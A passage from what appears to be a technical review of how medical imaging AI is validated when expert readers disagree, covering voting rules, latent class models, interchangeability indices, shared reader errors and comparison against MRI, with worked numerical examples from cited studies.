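The weaker kinds of reference standard are also the more common ones. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of apical periodontitis software, of which 33 used a human reading of the same image that the software had analysed and only eight used an independent reference.

### Turning several readings into one value

Suppose three readers put a patient's LVEF at 38%, 40% and 51%. The mean is 43% and the median is 40%. If the 51% was a slip, the median is the better choice. If all three made only ordinary random errors, the mean is better, because the standard error of a median of three is about 16% larger. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove an error that all the readers share. If each reader's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean of three has a standard error of 1.7 points. But if all three trace the chamber in a way that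 adds 2 points, their mean will still be 2 points too high on average.

Panels that assign grades often use a majority vote, which gives no result when every reader chooses a different grade. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) had three radiologists sort chest X-rays into five categories, from normal (1) to critical (5), and used the mean when no category had a majority. If the readers choose 1, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.7, which rounds to 3, a category none of them chose, while the median is 2.

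When a panel answers a yes-or-no question, the voting rule determines which errors remain. Suppose each of three readers finds 70% of fractures, wrongly reports a fracture in 5% of normal X-rays, and makes errors independently of the others. A majority vote finds 78% of the fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 0.7% of the normal X-rays. If one "yes" is enough, the panel finds 97% of the fractures but wrongly reports a fracture in 14% of the normal X-rays.

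Arbitration takes less of the experts' time, because a third reader sees only the cases on which the first two disagree. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (2024), the protocol for a trial of fracture software, assigns 500 X-rays to two specialist radiologists and has a senior colleague settle their disagreements. Any remaining large discrepancies are resolved at a meeting. For a yes-or-no question, arbitration gives the same answer as a majority vote of three, provided the third reader judges the image afresh. An arbitrator who knows that the first two disagreed may not judge it afresh. If the first two readers both miss a fracture, nobody looks at the image again.

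The remaining option is to have the readers discuss the case. This can bring out a detail that two of the three overlooked, but the group may defer to its most senior or confident member.

### Votes against discussion: Duggan and colleagues

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how reproducible these methods are. They selected 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals so that abnormal ones were common. Two panels of three radiologists, each drawn from a separate group, read every X-ray. Panel members first read alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online for up to two rounds, stopping early if they reached consensus. One group continued for up to three more rounds on unresolved findings, but the comparison below uses the answers after two.

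If a method gives a good reference, two panels that use it separately should reach the same answers. Duggan and colleagues measured agreement between panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no reliability.

| Finding | Two single readers | Majority votes | One "yes" is enough | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
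| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting was better than a single reader for every finding, though two panels of three readers each still disagreed a great deal about nodules and fluid. The best method depended on why readers disagreed. Readers may overlook a fracture but rarely dispute it once a colleague points it out, so counting a fracture as present if any reader reports it works as well as discussion. Readers looking for fluid in the lung see the same haze but differ over how much of it counts, and discussion helps settle this. For nodules, discussion made agreement between the panels slightly worse, because one panel began answering "possible" where it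 might have said "absent", and the analysis counted "possible" as present.

In at least one case, three radiologists settled a disagreement by measurement. Two had called a heart normal in size, but the third measured its width against that of the chest and convinced them it was not.

A high alpha shows only that another panel would probably give the same answer. Both panels can still be wrong, and Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check the panels' answers against. Panels can also disagree after discussion, as the two panels did when they debated one suspected collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

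### Models that estimate each reader's errors

A vote gives careful and careless readers equal weight. *Latent class analysis* estimates how reliable each reader is and weights their votes accordingly. It assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, in effect diseased and healthy. It also assumes that each reader has a fixed sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they call positive) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they call negative).

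One common way to fit the model starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. The computer treats these answers as true and works out each reader's sensitivity and specificity and the share of cases that are diseased. From those figures it calculates the probability that each case is diseased, given each reader's answer. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the computer repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

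The probability comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a case is diseased are

prior odds × one factor for each reader

where the factor is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) for a reader who said yes and (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity for one who said no. Suppose half of all cases are diseased, reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and readers B and C each have 60% and 90%. If A says yes and the other two say no, the odds are

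1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × (0.40 ÷ 0.90) × (0.40 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 3.6

or a probability of 78%. The model sides with A against the majority.

The method needs at least three readers. Two readers can produce four combinations of answers, which give three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of diseased cases. With three readers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

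This basic version also assumes that readers make their errors independently within each class. If every reader misses the same faint nodules, the model counts their agreement as evidence that the nodules are absent and overestimates every reader's accuracy. The classes it infers reflect the pattern in the readers' answers, which may not correspond to the disease.

STAPLE, short for "simultaneous truth and performance level estimation", applies the same reasoning to outlines. Each pixel is a case, and each reader votes on it by including it in the outline or leaving it out. STAPLE alternates between estimating each reader's sensitivity and specificity and estimating the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure. The reference outline usually contains the pixels with a probability above one half. The amount of background in the image can affect the result. Readers all agree that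 distant pixels lie outside a tumour, so adding more of them pushes every reader's estimated specificity towards 100%, and each vote for "inside" then carries more weight.

### How repetition improves a human count

Repetition reduces the random part of a human reference, and blood counts show by how much. In a *differential count*, a technician examines a stained blood film under a microscope and classifies white blood cells one by one to find the percentage of each type. If a share *p* of the cells is of one type and the technician counts *n* cells, the standard error of the percentage is

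√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If 5% of the white cells are of a given type, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the usual count of 100 cells and 1.1 for a count of 400. Two technicians who make no mistakes and each count 100 cells from the same blood could easily report 3% and 8%. A count can also miss rare cells entirely. If 2% of the white cells are blasts, immature cells that can indicate leukaemia, a count of 100 has a 13% chance of including none. *Performance of automated slidemakers and stainers in a working laboratory environment* (2010) notes that the observer then appears to have missed a significant abnormality.

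The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes a standard, H20, for testing automated counters against people. The first edition (1992) required two trained observers to count 400 cells between them from at least two films. In the second edition, *Reference Leukocyte (WBC) Differential Count (Proportional) and Evaluation of Instrumental Methods* (2007), CLSI revised the procedure for arbitrating disagreements between examiners. CLSI describes the method in this edition as laborious and time-consuming, and expects mainly manufacturers to use it. *Evaluation of Scopio Labs X100 Full Field PBS* (2021) tested software that analyses blood films. It followed the second edition and averaged two operators' counts, both for the microscope and for the software.

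Even 400 cells may be too few to test an analyser. Analysers typically count several thousand, and at 5,000 the standard error for a 5% cell type is 0.3 points. Nearly all the random scatter between such an analyser and a 400-cell visual count therefore comes from the visual count. The 2010 paper on slidemakers criticises the 1992 method for the same reason, but recommends it for comparing one visual count with another.

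Counting more cells does not correct an observer's misclassifications. A technician who consistently mistakes young neutrophils for mature ones will make the same error in 4,000 cells as in 100. *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (2026), which tested software against 15 experts, cites earlier studies in which experts differed widely over how to classify white cells.

The current edition of H20, *Reference Leukocyte Differential Count (Proportional) and Evaluation of Instrumental Methods* (Bains and Hanes, 2026), keeps the visual count as the reference but expands an alternative based on flow cytometry. Fluorescent antibodies attach to proteins on the cells, and a laser identifies each cell by its attached antibodies, so no observer has to classify the cells by eye. This slightly changes the measurand, from cells that look like neutrophils to cells that carry a neutrophil's proteins.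 Bains and Hanes intend the flow cytometry method for calibrating and validating instruments, not for routine care.

### When the panel misses the disease

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, measured how a study's results change when a panel replaces a better reference. They used 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with lung cancer confirmed by a pathologist and 50 from people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read all the X-rays, and Huh and colleagues combined their readings into five reference standards. Another ten radiologists then read the X-rays without software and, a month later, with it. The table gives the results for these readers without software and for the software alone, judged against each reference.

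| Reference | Cancers the reference found | Readers' sensitivity | Readers' specificity | Software's sensitivity | Software's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | all | 66.4% | 94.2% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% | 77.3% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 94.6% | 85.5% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 97.5% | 83.5% |
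| Consensus of three | 60.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 94.1% | 82.1% |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% |

Every expert reference overstated sensitivity and understated specificity, for both the readers and the software. A majority vote of the panel found about 34 of the 50 cancers, so the other 16 were counted as healthy, along with the 50 normal X-rays. Suppose the software found 32 of the 34 and 9 of the 16. Its true sensitivity is 41 out of 50, or 82%. Measured against the panel, its sensitivity is 32 out of 34, or 94%, and its specificity is 86%, because it appears to have raised 9 false alarms among 66 healthy people. All 9 are cancers that the panel missed. These invented counts give percentages close to those in the table.

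Measuring against the expert references also missed much of the software's benefit. With the software's help, the readers' sensitivity rose by 6.4 points against pathology and CT but by only 2.8 points against the majority vote. Their specificity rose by 3.5 points against pathology and CT but did not improve against the majority vote.

Latent class analysis came closest to the clinical reference, but its advantage was small. It found about two more of the 50 cancers than the majority vote did (3.8 percentage points), and it used ten experts while the vote used seven. The published confidence interval for its sensitivity, 70.9% to 74.3%, comes from repeatedly resampling the same X-rays and looks far too narrow. With a sample of 50 cancers, the uncertainty would normally be about 12 points either way. No statistical model could have found all 50 cancers, because eight were not visible on the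 X-ray.

A panel's errors can make the software look worse than it is, as well as better. Chalkidou and colleagues warn that an algorithm that outperforms human readers will appear to perform worse than they do, because it disagrees with their mistakes. Whether measured sensitivity is too high or too low depends largely on whether the software and the panel fail on the same cases. If the panel reports a cancer that isn't there and the software correctly doesn't, the study counts a miss, which lowers measured sensitivity. Measured sensitivity rises when both overlook the same faint nodule, because the study doesn't count that miss.

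Alkhattab and Bokhary work out the case of software that merely imitates its readers. Its sensitivity to the disease would be

reported sensitivity × readers' sensitivity + (1 − reported specificity) × (1 − readers' sensitivity)

If readers see 27% of the lesions on dental X-rays, a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98% imply a true sensitivity of only 26%. This figure is presented as a scenario, not a correction, and the lung study shows why the distinction matters. From the majority vote in that study, the formula predicts that the software should find 70% of cancers, but the software found 82.6%. It evidently detected many cancers that the panel had missed, which nobody could have known from the panel's readings alone.

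### Re-examining only the disagreements

Investigators who distrust their panel sometimes ask another expert to re-examine only the cases where the panel and the algorithm disagree, since one of the two must be wrong in each. This can inflate the algorithm's score.

Suppose the panel and an algorithm each judge whether a finding is present in 100 images. They agree on 80 and disagree on 20. The expert reviews the 20 and correctly sides with the algorithm in 12 and with the panel in 8. The algorithm's score rises from 80% to 92%. But if both were wrong on 10 of the 80 images where they agreed, the algorithm was right on only 70 + 12 = 82. Those 10 errors still count as successes because the expert reviewed only the disagreements.

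The algorithm's score also can't fall, because the expert reviews only the cases where the algorithm and the panel disagreed. Each time the expert overturns the panel, one of the algorithm's errors becomes a correct answer. Even an expert who decided by tossing a coin would raise the score to about 90%.

In this example the panel gains as much from the shared errors as the algorithm does, so the 4-point gap between them is correct. The comparison becomes unfair when the study then tests other readers against the revised reference. Those readers also disagree with the panel, sometimes rightly, but no one has reviewed their disagreements except where the algorithm disagreed too.

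The expert should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which cases are agreements and which are disputed. If 5 of 40 sampled agreements are wrong, about 10 of all 80 probably are, and the investigators can correct the score. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend this kind of partial checking when a better reference is too costly to apply to everyone, as long as the investigators select the sample by a known rule. Chalkidou and colleagues advise against dropping the disputed cases because that leaves a test set that is easier than real practice.

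### What STARD-AI asks

Readers can judge a study's reference standard only if the study describes it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, an established checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), the additions cover where the data came from, how people annotated them, and how developers built and externally tested the algorithm. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that, under STARD-AI, researchers should state which reference standard they used and why, how many people annotated the images, their qualifications, and how much their annotations varied.

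On the last point, only 17 of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed gave a figure for agreement on their own reference labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary's main criticism, however, is that STARD-AI and similar guidelines include no question about whether the reference came from information that the algorithm did not have. A study that tests software against a reading of the same X-ray can therefore complete every item on the checklist. They propose adding that question to an existing item, and suggest that studies without an independent reference call their result "concordance with the expert reading" instead of "detection".

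## How can an algorithm be judged when experts disagree and no true value is known?

A panel's mistakes distort any score measured against it, so investigators sometimes do without a reference standard. Instead, they measure how much readers differ from one another on the same patients and how much the algorithm differs from those readers. If the algorithm differs from the readers no more than they differ among themselves, replacing a reader with the algorithm adds no disagreement, a property called *interchangeability*.

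### From disagreement to accuracy

Suppose each reader records the true value plus an error. The readers' errors average zero and have a standard deviation of *r*. The algorithm's errors also average zero and have a standard deviation of *a*, and all the errors are independent. Subtracting one measurement from another in the same patient cancels the true value and leaves two errors, whose variances add:

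variance of the difference between two readers = *r*² + *r*² = 2*r*²

variance of the difference between algorithm and reader = *a*² + *r*²

The second variance is no larger than the first exactly when *a* is at most *r*. Researchers can therefore find out whether an unbiased algorithm is at least as accurate as a typical reader without knowing any patient's true value.

If errors in measuring left ventricular ejection fraction are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points for readers and 3 for the algorithm, then the differences between two readers have a standard deviation of 7.1 points (√50), and the differences between the algorithm and a reader have a standard deviation of 5.8 (√34). Even a perfect algorithm would typically differ from a single reader by about 5 points, so a difference of that size means little unless we know how much readers differ from each other.

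*An artificial intelligence framework for universal landmark matching and morphometry* reports the necessary figures for angles in the foot. The program first received 40 example images. Two radiologists and the program then measured the same X-rays. The table gives the average size of the difference between their measurements, in degrees.

| Angle | Radiologist 1 and radiologist 2 | Program and radiologist 1 | Program and radiologist 2 |
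|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways lean of the big toe | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| Inner arch | 3.82 | 2.63 | 3.03 |
| Tilt of the heel bone | 1.61 | 2.26 | 2.00 |
| Meary's angle (ankle bone to first long bone of the foot) | 4.73 | 7.18 | 4.34 |

The program could stand in for either radiologist on the first two angles, but not on the heel bone, where it differed from both radiologists by more than they differed from each other. On Meary's angle it was close to one radiologist and far from the other. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, which concerns a layer at the back of the eye, uses a rule that covers this case. A method counts as equal to a group of experts only if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree among themselves.

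### The individual equivalence index

Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, turned the comparison into a formal test, borrowing from research on whether one drug can replace another. Their *individual equivalence index* is

*γ* = average of (new − existing)² − average of (existing − existing)²

where "new" is a measurement by the new method and "existing" is one by the established method, here a reader. The second term needs two established measurements of each patient, so a study with only one reading per patient cannot use the index. If *b* is the algorithm's bias relative to the readers, the index works out as

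*γ* = *b*² + *a*² − *r*²

With *r* = 5, *a* = 3 and no bias, *γ* is −16. A negative index means the algorithm disagrees with readers less than they disagree with one another. A bias of 4 points would raise *γ* only to zero, so an algorithm that overestimates every patient's LVEF by 4 points on average could still count as interchangeable because its scatter is small. Obuchowski and colleagues present this trade-off as a feature of the index, but a clinic that treats patients below a fixed cutoff has reason to examine the bias separately.

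Investigators choose an *equivalence limit*, the largest acceptable value of *γ*, when they plan the study. The null hypothesis is that *γ* exceeds this limit. They can claim interchangeability only if they reject that hypothesis, which requires the whole plausible range of *γ* to lie below the limit.

Because *γ* is in squared units, some studies set the limit on its square root. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, used a limit of 3°. How much error this limit allows in a new method depends on the readers' own error. If the readers' error is 5°, an unbiased new method may have an error of up to √(25 + 9), or 5.8°, which is 17% larger. If their error is 2°, the new method's error may be up to 3.6°, which is 80% larger.

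For categories, the index is the difference between how often an expert's repeated measurements agree with each other and how often they agree with the algorithm's. Obuchowski and colleagues applied it to choosing the size of an artificial heart valve from a CT scan. An expert measured 109 patients twice by hand and twice with semiautomated software. The two manual measurements led to the same valve size in 103 patients (94.5%), while manual and semiautomated measurements led to the same size 87.6% of the time. Switching to the software would therefore add about 7 percentage points of disagreement, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 12.2.

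### Bone age

Doctors use a child's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is, to investigate unusual growth. In the Greulich and Pyle method, a reader compares an X-ray of the left hand with an atlas of hands at known ages and records the age of the best match. No scan or tissue sample can give a truer value, so bone age is a natural use for the index.

In the thesis *Statistical Methodologies for Assessing an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Software*, written in cooperation with the manufacturer ImageBiopsy Lab, Chung (2022) tested the company's program PANDA on 342 patients. Three paediatric radiologists read each X-ray independently. The mean squared difference was 125.4 months squared between radiologists and 91.2 between PANDA and a radiologist. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives an index of −34.2. Chung took the square root of its size and kept the minus sign,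 giving −5.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.1 to −4.8. PANDA passed because the whole interval was below the limit of zero.

Chung interprets the −5.8 as a reduction of about 6 months in the differences between readers, which overstates the benefit. The root-mean-square difference was 11.2 months between two radiologists and 9.5 between PANDA and a radiologist, a reduction of 1.6 months. The 6-month figure is larger because it is the square root of the difference between the squares of those two values.

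If all the errors were independent, these figures would also give the size of a radiologist's error and of PANDA's. Half of 125.4 is 62.7, so a radiologist's error would be the square root of 62.7, or about 7.9 months. Subtracting 62.7 from 91.2 leaves 28.5, so PANDA's error, including any bias, would be the square root of 28.5, or about 5.3 months.

The advantage was smaller in *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* (Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and an endocrinologist read X-rays from 243 children within the manufacturer's intended age range for PANDA. The index was −14.3, with an interval from −27.6 to −1.1. It was −22.2 for girls (−40.4 to −4.0) and −6.9 for boys (−26.0 to 12.7). Gräfe and colleagues conclude that PANDA is interchangeable with readers for both sexes, but the boys' interval extends above zero, so the test does not establish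 this for boys. Bias explains most of the gap between the sexes. PANDA's average difference from the readers' mean was almost zero in girls but 3.4 months in boys, which adds 11.6 (3.4²) to the boys' index. Gräfe and colleagues describe their validation as independent of the vendor, ImageBiopsy Lab, although two of the six authors work there.

### The choice of readers

How accurate an algorithm must be to pass depends on how accurate the readers in the study are. Suppose two careful readers have errors of 3 points and a careless third has an error of 9. Their average error variance is 33, so an unbiased algorithm passes with an error of up to 5.7 points, nearly twice that of either careful reader. Chung faced a similar problem in using the radiologists' limits of agreement with one another, about −21 to +23 months, as the largest acceptable differences for PANDA. Chung conceded that an error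 of one or two years could be serious in a young child.

The result also depends on which human measurements are compared. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* evaluates automated LVEF with a related statistic, the individual equivalence coefficient, which measures disagreement between software and people relative to disagreement among people. The human values came from the routine clinical report and from a core laboratory, a specialised centre that reads scans for research. Any systematic difference between routine and laboratory practice increases the human disagreement, which makes the test easier for the software to pass.

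### Extending the idea to outlines

Nobody can subtract one outline from another as if they were numbers. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, a study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore replaced the squared difference with 1 − Dice, the shortfall from perfect overlap:

*δ* = average (1 − Dice) between algorithm and readers − average (1 − Dice) between pairs of readers

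Suppose three readers outline a tumour and their pairwise Dice coefficients are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, while the algorithm's coefficients with them are 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80. The average shortfall from 1 is 0.18 among the readers and 0.22 between the algorithm and the readers, so *δ* for this image is the difference, 0.04. The method averages *δ* over all images and calculates a confidence interval from the spread of the individual values.

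Hu, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, extended the formula to any measure of dissimilarity, including the Hausdorff distance. They tested it in simulations with 2 to 9 readers and 100 to 500 images. Each simulation shifted, stretched and roughened true outlines to imitate the readers and the algorithm. When the algorithm's distortions followed the same pattern as the readers', the method wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time in most settings. When the patterns differed, the miss rate was usually close to 0%. It exceeded 20% where the difference was tiny, such as 0.01 in Dice, and fell with more images or readers. In some settings, testing with the Hausdorff distance revealed a difference that testing with Dice tended to miss, or vice versa.

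The 2025 simulations, which used only Dice, gave slightly worse results when the outlines were distorted. False alarms and misses both averaged 7%, and the miss rate varied widely between settings.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on real lung nodules. They trained a standard segmentation network on the majority vote of four radiologists' outlines and tested it on 124 other patients from the same database. The average Dice coefficient was 0.76 between radiologists and 0.69 between the network and a radiologist. The difference was 0.072 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.087), so the network was not interchangeable with the panel.

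Both versions treat the readers as fixed, so the confidence interval accounts for variation between samples of images but not between panels of readers. A result from four radiologists may not hold for another four, no matter how many images the study includes.

### Which hypothesis has to be rejected

Unlike Obuchowski's test, the test for outlines has the null hypothesis that the algorithm and the readers are similar (*δ* = 0). An algorithm passes if the result is not statistically significant, but Hu and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that a pass does not prove the algorithm and the readers are the same. They chose this null hypothesis for simplicity.

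Suppose the true and observed gaps in Dice are both 0.01, with the same variation between images as in the lung example. The last column applies Obuchowski's approach with an invented limit of 0.03.

| Images | 95% confidence interval | Null hypothesis: no gap | Null hypothesis: gap above 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.025 to 0.045 | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| 124 | −0.004 to 0.024 | Not rejected | Rejected: interchangeable |
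| 500 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Rejected: different | Rejected: interchangeable |

If investigators pass an algorithm whenever a test fails to reject interchangeability, a small study gives the manufacturer the best chance of passing. With 500 images, the same algorithm fails because of a difference that may not matter to any patient. Under Obuchowski's approach, a small study cannot support a claim of interchangeability, and more data help an algorithm that should pass.

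The FDA now offers the outline method as a tool named SegAgree. According to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the tool is meant to help interpret results, especially borderline ones, and reports the mean difference with its confidence interval. Users can compare the interval with their own limit, provided they choose that limit before seeing the result.

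A test can set a limit and still be easy to pass. *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours* allowed agreement between model and expert to be lower than agreement between experts by up to 20% of a measure's range, which is 0.20 for Dice. The lung network described above, which failed its own test, would have been well within that margin.

### Scoring readers against their own average

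Many studies skip the pairwise comparison and instead average the readers' measurements, then calculate how far the algorithm and each reader lie from that average. This method favours the readers, because each reader's error shifts the average towards that reader's own value.

With three readers, the deviations from the average have these standard deviations:

reader: √(*r*² × 2/3)

algorithm: √(*a*² + *r*²/3)

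If *r* and *a* are both 5, a reader deviates by 4.1 points and the equally good algorithm by 5.8. The algorithm would need to reduce its error to 2.9 to match the readers' deviation of 4.1. With two readers, it would need to reduce its error to zero.

Investigators can remove the gap between reader and algorithm by leaving out each reader in turn. They compare both the first reader and the algorithm with the average of the second and third readers, then repeat this for the other two readers. Reader and algorithm then both deviate from the average by √(25 + 12.5), or 6.1 points.

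In *Automated spinopelvic measurements on radiographs with artificial intelligence* (Hoppe, Rueckel and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists and three surgeons measured the spine and pelvis on 65 X-rays. The median of their six measurements was the reference for both the software and the readers, so each reader was compared with a value that included their own measurement.

| Measurement | Software's average error | Readers' average errors | Mean of the six readers |
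|---|---|---|---|
| Upper back curve | 3.14° | 1.97–3.87° | 2.58° |
| Lower back curve | 3.71° | 1.86–5.88° | 3.23° |
| Slope of the sacrum | 4.56° | 2.20–4.76° | 3.13° |
| Forward lean of the spine | 2.44 mm | 1.22–2.79 mm | 2.07 mm |

Hoppe and colleagues emphasise that the software was within the readers' range on all four measurements, but it was near the bottom of that range, beating two of the six readers on the upper back curve and one on each of the others. The study design explains much of this low ranking, because if all errors are Normal and equally large, software scored against the median of six readers will appear to have an average error about 25% larger than theirs. The software's average error was actually 22% larger for the upper back, 15% for the lower back, 46% for the sacrum and 18% for forward lean. The software was therefore probably about as accurate as an average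 reader on three of the measurements and worse on the sacrum, though with 65 X-rays these percentages are rough.

Hoppe and colleagues also cite an analysis of variance that found no significant difference between the software's errors and any reader's. Again, failing to find a difference does not show that the errors are similar. The test also seems to have compared signed errors, because it found a significant difference in the upper back curve between two readers whose average absolute errors were 1.98° and 1.97°, which can happen only if they erred in different directions. This kind of test can detect bias, but software with large errors in both directions would pass it.

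The software's handicap shrinks as more experts contribute to the reference. *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* scored software and 13 experts against the median of those experts. The same reasoning suggests that software as good as the experts would show a scatter only about 8% larger than theirs.

Some comparisons unfairly favour the software instead. Chung compared PANDA with the average of three radiologists, but took the acceptable limits from differences between single radiologists. An average is less noisy than one reader, so unbiased software could have an error about 29% larger than a radiologist's and still differ from the average by no more than two radiologists typically differ from each other.

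In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned leaving out one annotator at a time into a formal procedure. They designed it for language models that label text and images, but it also handles numbers. The test needs at least three human annotators. It leaves out each annotator in turn and counts how often the model is at least as close to the others as that person is, and how often that person is at least as close as the model. The null hypothesis is that the model is not good enough, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test also gives the model a small allowance because it costs less than a person. That allowance would be hard to defend for a measurement that guides treatment.

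Counting wins ignores the size of the errors. A program that is 1 point closer than the reader in 80 of 100 patients but 30 points further away in the other 20 would win easily. The equivalence index squares the differences, so the 20 large errors would weigh heavily against the program.

### Errors that readers and algorithm share

All these methods assume that the readers and the algorithm err independently. Any error they share cancels in the subtraction, just as the true value does. This is the main objection to treating interchangeability as evidence of accuracy.

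Suppose the readers and the algorithm, with errors of 5 and 3 points, also share an error that varies between patients with a standard deviation of 6 points. Foreshortened views of the heart could cause such an error. The study would find the same differences as before, 7.1 points between readers and 5.8 between algorithm and reader, because the shared error cancels when one measurement is subtracted from another. But the readers' true error would now be √(25 + 36), or 7.8 points, and the algorithm's would be 6.7.

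An algorithm that avoided the shared error would do worse in the study. Its true error would be only 3 points, but it would differ from readers by √(9 + 25 + 36), or 8.4, which is more than they differ from one another. It would therefore fail the test despite being the most accurate.

An algorithm is likely to share readers' errors when developers fit it to readers' measurements. ImageBiopsy Lab trained PANDA on more than 12,000 hand X-rays. The radiologists who assigned bone ages to those X-rays used the same atlas as the radiologists who later tested PANDA. The simulations by Hu and colleagues cannot show how much shared errors matter, because they produce each outline by separately distorting a known true outline.

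Using different readers for training and testing helps reveal a reader's personal habits. In the stroke study, the model was trained on one expert's outlines and tested against those of two others. This comparison will show if the first expert tends to draw larger outlines than the other two, but it cannot detect a convention that all three were taught or a fault in the image.

Whether a shared habit counts as an error depends on how the measured quantity is defined. If bone age means the average that a very large number of experts would assign using the atlas, a habit they all share is part of the definition. But a heart chamber's volume doesn't depend on readers' judgement, so a shared habit of tracing its outline too tightly is an error.

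### Can an algorithm be more accurate than the readers who trained it?

An algorithm trained on fallible readers' measurements does not have to reproduce all their mistakes. Suppose 25 training videos look almost identical and show hearts with the same LVEF, and each has one reader's value with a random error of 5 points. A network that cannot distinguish the videos gives them all the same answer, and the total squared error is smallest when that answer is the average of the 25 values, which has a standard error of 1 point. Real videos are never so alike, but a network fitted to thousands of them combines information from similar ones in much the same way.

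Training averages out errors unrelated to anything in the image, such as a slip of the hand, but only partly averages out differences between readers' habits. If three readers label equal shares of similar videos and their biases are +4, 0 and −1 points, the network will tend towards a bias of +1. A network trained only on the first reader's labels would average out that reader's random slips but keep the full +4 bias.

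Errors linked to the image remain. If readers trace the chamber too large whenever the heart wall is faint, the network will associate faint walls with larger chambers, and more videos labelled the same way will strengthen that association. The advantage also shrinks if the training set is so small that the network reproduces individual readings, including their mistakes, or if a clinic's images differ from those used in training.

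PANDA's estimated error of 5.3 months against the radiologists' 7.9 is what such averaging would produce. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since PANDA reports bone age to the nearest month while the radiologists chose an atlas image or a point between two. But both estimates leave out any error that PANDA and the radiologists share. If a shared error added six months to every reading, the mean squared differences would still be 91.2 and 125.4.

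## Which comes closer when there is an independent reference?

If readers and an algorithm make the same error, only an independent measurement can reveal it. That measurement can come from another type of scan or from a date that doctors established months earlier. Where no better measurement exists, some studies follow patients and compare how well each value predicted their outcomes.

### The aortic root on ultrasound and MRI

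Blood leaves the heart through a short channel, the left ventricular outflow tract. Beyond the valve, the aorta bulges into the sinuses of Valsalva and then narrows at the sinotubular junction. Cardiologists use the diameter of the outflow tract to calculate blood flow, and the widths further up to decide when a stretched aorta needs surgery. *Real-life clinical validation of artificial intelligence-assisted echocardiography for aortic root* (Mołek-Dziadosz, Bondarchuk and colleagues, 2026) compared ultrasound measurements by two experts and the program Us2.ai with MRI at all three sites. Each patient had the MRI scan within seven days of the ultrasound. The table gives the ICC with MRI for the experts and the program in 169 patients, and the share of automated values that differed from the MRI value by a clinically significant amount.

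| Site | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Software | Software's large misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow tract | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 36.7% (2 mm or more) |
| Sinotubular junction | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 20% (4 mm or more) |
| Sinuses of Valsalva | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 11.8% (4 mm or more) |

The software came closer to MRI than either expert at the outflow tract, fell between them at the junction and was further off than both at the sinuses. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so Mołek-Dziadosz and colleagues reasonably call the agreement comparable. But the comparison slightly favours the software, because the main analysis left out 14 patients who had usable recordings but for whom the software did not produce all three measurements. Their images were probably harder to measure than average.

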